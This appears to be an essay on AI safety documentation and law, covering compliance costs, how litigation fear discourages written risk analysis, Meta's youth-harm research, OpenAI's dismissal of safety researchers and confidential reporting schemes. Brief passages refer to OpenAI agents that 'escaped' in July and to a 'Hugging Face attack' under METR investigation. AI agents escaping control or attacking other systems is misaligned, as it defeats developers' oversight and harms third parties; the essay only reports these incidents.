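AI models that write documentation could make empty documents harder to recognise. Readers could tell from the walruses that nobody had thought about the Gulf. A language model asked for a spill plan today would probably list the right animals, name the right suppliers and vary the wording for each company. The plan could have just as little connection to real equipment, but without the mistakes that made this obvious in the old plans. Readers could no longer take length and polish as evidence that anyone had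 spent time on the subject.

AI can also check documents. Sovrano and colleagues tested this by writing draft technical files for two open-source systems, one for assessing credit and one for estimating medical costs. AI tools then scored how well each draft answered questions based on the AI Act's requirements, and three legal experts judged the drafts independently. ChatGPT alone did poorly, especially on longer documents. A tool called DoXpert, which first finds the passages relevant to each question, agreed moderately well with the experts. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results probably understate what current models can do.

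The main limit of such a check is that it covers only the document, and better models won't change that. It can detect that a developer hasn't mentioned testing for bias, but not whether a test the developer describes took place. The ChatGPT method also split long files into pieces and kept the highest score for each question, so a confident claim in one chapter could earn full marks even if the developer had contradicted it in another.

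A more useful tool would compare the document with the test logs and flag any safeguard that no engineer had switched on or any result from the wrong version of the model. That would address the 737 MAX problem directly. It would still need trustworthy logs and a person with the authority to act on what it found.

Writing also takes time from other work. Suppose 12 specialists have ten weeks to test a model, for a total of 120 person-weeks. If the required documents take 24 of those, the specialists lose a fifth of their testing time unless the company hires more people or delays the launch. The loss may be worth it, since writing up a test properly can reveal that it was badly designed. But few people understand tests for dangerous biological capabilities, and often they are the only ones who can write about those tests accurately.

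Medicine shows how large this burden can become. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors and found that they spent nearly two hours on electronic records and desk work for every hour with patients. Much of that work helps patients, so it isn't all waste. Frontier developers don't generally publish how their safety staff divide their time, so it is difficult to tell whether documentation is displacing tests.

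### What compliance costs, and who pays

The best-known cost estimates are 2021 forecasts of what companies would spend under the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The European Commission, which wanted the law, published low figures in its impact assessment, drawing on a study it had commissioned from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, used the same study to reach a much more alarming total.

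| Who produced the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification |
| CEPS, ICF and Wavestone | All the main requirements for one system, starting from nothing | About €29,300, of which €4,390 is for documents and records |
| CEPS, ICF and Wavestone | A new quality management system for the whole company | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,000 a year |
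| Center for Data Innovation | The whole European economy over five years | €31 billion |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. The Commission treated human oversight as a separate cost for organisations using AI, and assumed that developers already did some of the required work. The Center for Data Innovation applied the study's costs to AI investment in general. Researchers at CEPS objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk, and that their own figures described a company starting with no good practices.

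In the commissioned study, documents and records make up only 15 per cent of the cost of one system, while accuracy and robustness make up 37 per cent and human oversight 27 per cent. If these proportions are roughly right, a company that produces the documents and skips the rest saves most of the money. That gives it a strong reason to document safety work without doing it, and a regulator that checks only the documents would not prevent this.

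These sums matter little to the largest developers. A quality management system costing €193,000 would take 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue at a company that brings in €10 billion, but 19 per cent at one that brings in €1 million. Small firms also need outside lawyers. Sovrano and colleagues cite standard rates of €65 to €125 an hour in Germany, which they regard as a minimum, and point to a shortage of lawyers who know the AI Act.

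The American frontier laws mostly exempt small companies, but the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system does, so even a five-person company selling software that ranks job applicants must complete a technical file. The Act lets small firms use a simplified form, which lowers the cost of writing, but they still have to test their software for bias and accuracy. A firm that can afford the form but not the tests has a strong incentive to buy a template instead of testing.

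## When the fear of lawsuits keeps analysis off paper

A thorough risk analysis can be used in court against the company that writes it. Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company records that the model sometimes encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves. If a teenager later dies, the family's lawyers can obtain the note through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. They can then use it to show that the company knew about the danger, rather than having to argue that it should have known, and a jury may add punitive damages.

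A company that foresees this can look for problems and fix them, look for problems and hide them, or avoid looking.

### When ignorance is the cheapest choice

Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw. A $1 million study would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. A company that leaves the flaw in place expects to pay $20 million in damages if it seems not to have known, or $60 million if someone proves that it did. A hidden finding has a 10 per cent chance of coming out, so hiding a flaw costs an average of $24 million (0.9 × $20 million + 0.1 × $60 million). These invented figures give the following expected costs.

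| Rule | Don't look | Look and fix | Look and hide | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages are higher if the company knew | $2.0m | $4.0m | $3.4m | Don't look |
| The same, plus a $3 million fine for having no analysis | $5.0m | $4.0m | $3.4m | Look and hide |
| Damages are $60 million whether or not the company knew | $6.0m | $4.0m | $7.0m | Look and fix |
| Damages are higher if the company knew, but the fix costs only $5 million | $2.0m | $1.5m | $3.4m | Look and fix |

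The $3 million fine makes the company run the study, but the company then saves money by leaving the flaw out of the document. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, would not even make the company run the study, because skipping it would still cost only $3 million.

With the larger fine, the company would fix the flaw if a hidden finding had more than a 25 per cent chance of coming out. Auditors and whistleblowers can help by raising that chance. But if ignorance carries no penalty, a greater chance of exposure just gives the company another reason not to look for flaws.

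American courts sometimes penalise ignorance. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. But victims usually still have to prove that a product harmed them, which is hard if nobody has studied the product. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that this burden of proof rewards chemical companies for not testing.

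Chemical companies also hid, or at least failed to report, evidence of risk that they had found. American law requires them to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly about evidence that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to cap the penalties for companies that searched their files for unreported evidence, and they handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some companies may have misunderstood what they had to report. The offer could not reveal anything about studies that companies had chosen not to run.

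### Why lawyers discourage reports on cyberattacks

After hackers break into a company, the company often hires a law firm, which brings in technical investigators. This arrangement may let the company claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the aftermath of such break-ins in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drawing on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others.

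None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers had changed their practice after a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report in 2020. One lawyer said that about three quarters of cases had produced a written report before that ruling, and at most a quarter did now.

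When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely. One told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a client carried out only three of nine suggestions and then suffered another attack, the list would help prove negligence.

Many lawyers thought passing on the advice orally was enough. Investigators disagreed, because reading out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is impractical, and staff who hear the advice may leave before acting on it. They also said engineers found it harder to argue for a bigger security budget without a report to show their managers. Lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company had good security, so there tended to be less written about the worst failures.

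The interviews can't show how common these practices are, or whether companies without reports suffered more attacks afterwards. Some of the lawyers' caution may also have been excessive, because most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that specialist law firms stress the legal danger partly to keep control of this work.

The results were more encouraging for documents written before an attack, which are closer to the ones AI laws require. Most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits had little effect on security assessments, because the benefit to the company of finding a weakness early far outweighed the legal risk. There were exceptions, such as a lawyer who saw a terrible assessment and told the investigators to leave it as a draft.

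This reassurance may not apply to AI's most serious dangers. A company with weak security is likely to be the victim itself, but a dangerous model mainly threatens people outside the company.

### Meta's research on young users

Lawsuits and whistleblowers have revealed much about how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, handled research on harm to young people. The American lawsuits also involve TikTok, Snap and Google, but the evidence about Meta is the most detailed.

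In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. According to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then suggested to senior colleagues that the company might do less of this research, noting that Apple did not seem to study such things. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that Meta considered outsourcing sensitive studies or disbanding some teams, but favoured centralising access to the research. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

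In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025), a researcher at Meta until 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports on sensitive subjects. In one of his studies, 44 per cent of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported harm within three weeks. Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research, he says, because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says Meta told him to erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual demands while using the headsets.

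If his account is right, Meta both avoided finding out and hid what it had found. Five other current and former employees took part in the disclosure. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built on a few examples, and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules could explain some deletions, but not removing a question from a survey of adults.

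An earlier dispute concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the research, according to court filings described in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). A Meta spokesman quoted by LegalReader said the study was a pilot, and that the company stopped because the pilot had failed to rule out expectation effects. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to.

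This is a reasonable scientific objection, but a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study.

Plaintiffs also say Meta's researchers found that 3.1 per cent of Facebook users had severe problems controlling their use and another 55 per cent had mild ones, but that Meta published only the 3.1 per cent figure, presenting it as an upper bound (The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes the filing). Meta says the plaintiffs' case relies on cherry-picked quotations.

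Courts have disagreed about the lawyers' role. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., examined four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023, when the company already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on legal advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* denied Meta attorney-client privilege, which does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The judge found probable cause to suspect misconduct but did not decide whether any had occurred.

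Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Two California courts upheld the privilege for the same documents in January 2026, one of them partly because the versions from before and after the legal advice both still existed. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argued that lawyers routinely give such advice, for example to stop an employee from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion. In July the District's appeals court let the Washington ruling stand, but it considered only whether the judge had made a clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

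A California court held that legal advice about the direction of a company's future research stays confidential as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it from the court. By that reasoning, a lawyer can advise a company not to study a danger, and the public may never learn why the company didn't study it.

The research Meta did carry out became costly. Lawyers in New Mexico questioned Zuckerberg about its findings, and a court there ordered Meta to pay $567 million (Associated Press, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026). Later in August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

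That settlement is 17,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. An AI company's lawyers may reasonably worry far more about what a risk analysis could cost in court than about the fine for writing a vague one. But the case also shows why courts need such documents, which helped the states press for safer products.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say what the information was.

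The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

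Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and OpenAI has since given METR and three other groups wider access. No public evidence shows that OpenAI acted out of fear of lawsuits, although California had begun the investigation that later led to the state's lawsuit. Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious if they don't know which action led to it.

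SB 53 might not have protected the researchers for contacting METR. It protects employees who report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR.

There is little evidence yet on whether system cards became more guarded after SB 53 took effect. The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's later cards could reflect legal caution or just confusion between its two frameworks, and the company's October disclosures about its agents suggest it did not become more guarded. A better test would be to compare how many failed safeguards and known weaknesses developers reported for similar models before and after January 2026.

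### Making it safer to write things down

Aviation has protected candid reporting for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

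Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

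NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that many people will describe their mistakes when it is safe to do so. It is much harder to say how many crashes the reports prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The public can read about the dangers but not the names of the pilots and airlines.

It would be hard to keep sources anonymous in an AI version of the aviation scheme. Thousands of pilots might have misread a particular chart, but only a handful of laboratories could have built a model that broke into another company's servers. That scheme also mainly protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas AI developers worry about lawsuits against the company.

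**Confidential filing** with a regulator avoids some of these problems, and California already receives private summaries of the risks from internal use. Filing privately hides a company's weaknesses from rivals and hackers, but outsiders can't check whether officials read the file or act on it, as with BP's oil spill plan. It also may not protect the company in court, since the other side may still be able to demand the company's own copy.

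**Reports barred from court** can still be public. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, anyone can read its conclusions, but lawyers can't use them in a lawsuit for damages, only the facts that investigators collected. Victims may therefore have to pay experts to establish a cause that officials have already identified.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar bargain for cyberattacks. A company's investigation after an attack would be privileged, even if the company shared the results with insurers or regulators, but it would have to disclose a standard set of facts about what happened. They would not protect assessments written before an attack, because they found little sign that fear of lawsuits distorts them. Their interviews give reasons the proposal might work but don't establish that it would.

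For AI, this could protect OpenAI's internal account of why its agents escaped in July, while a court could still see the test logs and earlier risk analyses. Protecting every risk analysis would go much further. It would have stopped the states from using much of Meta's research against the company.

Regulators can penalise companies for failing to analyse risks without letting them keep their analyses secret, and the EU's €200 million fine against Temu shows that such penalties can be large. But if companies respond by choosing tests they expect to pass, the public might get more documents and learn less from each one.

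**Whistleblower protection** makes hiding a result riskier. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards help. Protection from retaliation also matters, because most employees who gave their names lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

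Reports to officials often stay confidential, so the public may not learn of a danger until the government acts. Companies can also respond by letting fewer employees see the evidence. According to Sattizahn, Meta locked down internal discussion groups after Haugen's leak, which made it nearly impossible for teams to share data and work together on user safety.
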